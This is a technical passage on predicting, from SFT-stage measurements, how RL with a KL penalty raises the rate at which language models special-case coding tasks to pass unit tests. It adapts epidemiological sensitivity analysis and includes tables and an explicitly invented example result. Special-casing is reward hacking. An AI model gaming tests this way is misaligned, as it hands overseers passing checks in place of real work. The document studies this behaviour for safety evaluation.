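A developer with only SFT results can still calculate how strongly RL would have to favor a behavior to change the decision. Suppose a model special-cases in 0.01 percent of responses after SFT, and the developer can tolerate 1 percent. The odds would have to rise 101-fold to reach that limit. The natural logarithm of 101 is 4.6, so under the tilt a reward gap of 4.6 times β is enough, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. On problems that honest attempts never solve, a pass-or-fail check gives a gap of 1, so the low rate after SFT is no reason to expect an acceptable rate after RL on those problems.

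The table gives the reward gap that would bring a behavior to 1 percent.

| Rate after SFT | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.0046 |
| 1 in a million | 9.2 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.0092 |

The calculation can sometimes rule out a large increase. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so at β = 1 the model that starts at 0.01 percent can't rise above 0.03 percent at the optimum. Without a KL penalty, there is no tipping point to calculate, because any positive gap is enough if training continues long enough and samples the behavior. The starting rate also needs good evidence. To establish with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 0.01 percent, you need about 30,000 responses with no instances of the behavior.

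Epidemiologists do nearly the same calculation when they apply a trial's results to people outside it. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, assume that the odds of an outcome outside the trial are $e^{\eta}$ times the odds for similar people in it. If $g$ is the trial's rate, the rate outside is

$$\frac{e^{\eta} g}{e^{\eta} g + 1 - g}.$$

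This is the exponential tilt again, with $\eta$ in place of the reward gap divided by β. When $\eta = 0$, the trial's result carries over unchanged. Dahabreh and colleagues can't learn the true value of $\eta$ from trial data, so they repeat the analysis over a range of values and see how the conclusion changes.

In the paper's example, a study of heart surgery, $\eta$ ranges from 0 to 1, which the paper describes as fairly broad. An $\eta$ of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. Raising a rate from 0.01 percent to 1 percent takes an $\eta$ of 4.6, and a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.04 gives an $\eta$ of 25. A range that is cautious in medicine would therefore be far too narrow for predicting levels after RL.

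Rankings can change well within the medical range. In the surgery example, Dahabreh and colleagues let $\eta$ raise the risk under one treatment while lowering it under the other. RL can likewise move two base models in opposite directions. If the models special-case in 1 and 3 percent of responses after SFT, their order reverses when RL adds more than 0.56 to the first model's log-odds of special-casing and subtracts more than 0.56 from the second's. At β = 0.1, this corresponds to a difference of just 0.11 between their reward gaps.

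Choosing a plausible range for $\eta$ is the hard part. In *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) carried a treatment's effect on platelet counts from one center of a hepatitis C trial to another. They used the variation in average counts across all ten centers to decide how large an unexplained difference to consider. They tried differences of up to 60 units in either direction, and the estimated effect changed sign at about 25 to 30 units in one direction. A developer could similarly take the range of $\eta$ from the intercepts in published RL runs, if those runs used comparable rewards.

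*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* criticizes some earlier methods because their parameters are hard to interpret. In RL, $\eta$ has a concrete meaning, and a developer can estimate the reward gap by scoring the starting model's own responses under the planned reward. If a behavior is too rare to appear in those responses, the developer can write and score a few examples.

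When some RL runs exist but an important feature of the new recipe is still unknown, a sensitivity analysis fits better. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where researchers measured a variable in the trial but not in the target population. They specify a plausible range for the variable's average in that population and plot the result across that range.

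For example, suppose earlier runs show that the intercept is −0.5 plus 5 times the share of training problems that the model can't solve honestly. If that share will be between 10 and 40 percent in the new recipe and the slope is 1, a base model with a metric of 10 percent will end between 10 and 33 percent. To keep the final metric below 20 percent, the developer would need to keep the share below about 26 percent. These predictions are extrapolations unless the earlier runs cover shares from 10 to 40 percent.

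### Match the claim to the result

Pearl and Bareinboim describe transportability as a "license" to carry a finding to a new setting. The held-out test can support several such licenses.

| Result under the held-out recipe | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Order and rates both right with no run under that recipe | Level and ranking |
| Order right, and rates right once a run or two has set the intercept | Ranking, plus level after calibration |
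| Order right, but differences no larger than those between repeated runs | Ranking, with little practical value |
| Order wrong, or a slope near zero | Neither |
| All rates near 0 or 100 percent | None until a better measurement |

A tipping-point calculation alone supports less than any successful test does, because it depends entirely on the tilt. It can show that a conclusion would hold under any reward the recipe allows, or that a small reward gap would overturn it.

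The claim should also state its own limits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template in which a result names the population, the condition, the estimated effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period, and adds that anything further requires more evidence. A version for a base-model safety metric, with invented results, might read:

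> Across six base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with similar pretraining data, the share of misaligned answers on our two-option questions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the rate of special-casing on 500 unseen coding tasks after RL. Every model went through the same SFT and then 2,000 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward was 1 for passing all unit tests and 0 otherwise, and the KL penalty, measured from the SFT checkpoint, had a coefficient β of 0.1. Predicting the rate itself, rather than the ranking, required one run under this recipe. We have not tested other rewards, a lower β, longer runs or other SFT data.

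The metric should be tested again if any item in the last sentence changes. A new reward should always prompt a new test, because it can change the reward gaps of different base models by different amounts. A lower β should also prompt one, even with the same reward. If every response of a given kind earns the same reward, halving β squares the odds multipliers. In the second RL recipe above, 40, 20, 10 and 2 would become 1,600, 400, 100 and 4. The four models would end at 98.8, 97.8, 96.2 and 72.7 percent, the exact reverse of the order the metric predicts.

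Raising β is safer because, under the same assumption, the difference between two models' log-odds is linear in 1/β. If their order is correct when RL begins and at β = 0.1, it is therefore also correct at every higher β. Removing the penalty, resetting the reference model between rounds or extending the run requires new runs on at least the two base models at the ends of the range.

If the SFT data changes, the developer should check the new examples for cheating, remeasure the checkpoint that enters RL, and repeat the RL test if the models' ranking has changed. A new prompt order, learning rate or number of rollouts also requires a check on those two models, though not necessarily the full study. If only the mix of user requests changes, the developer can reweight the existing results without new training.
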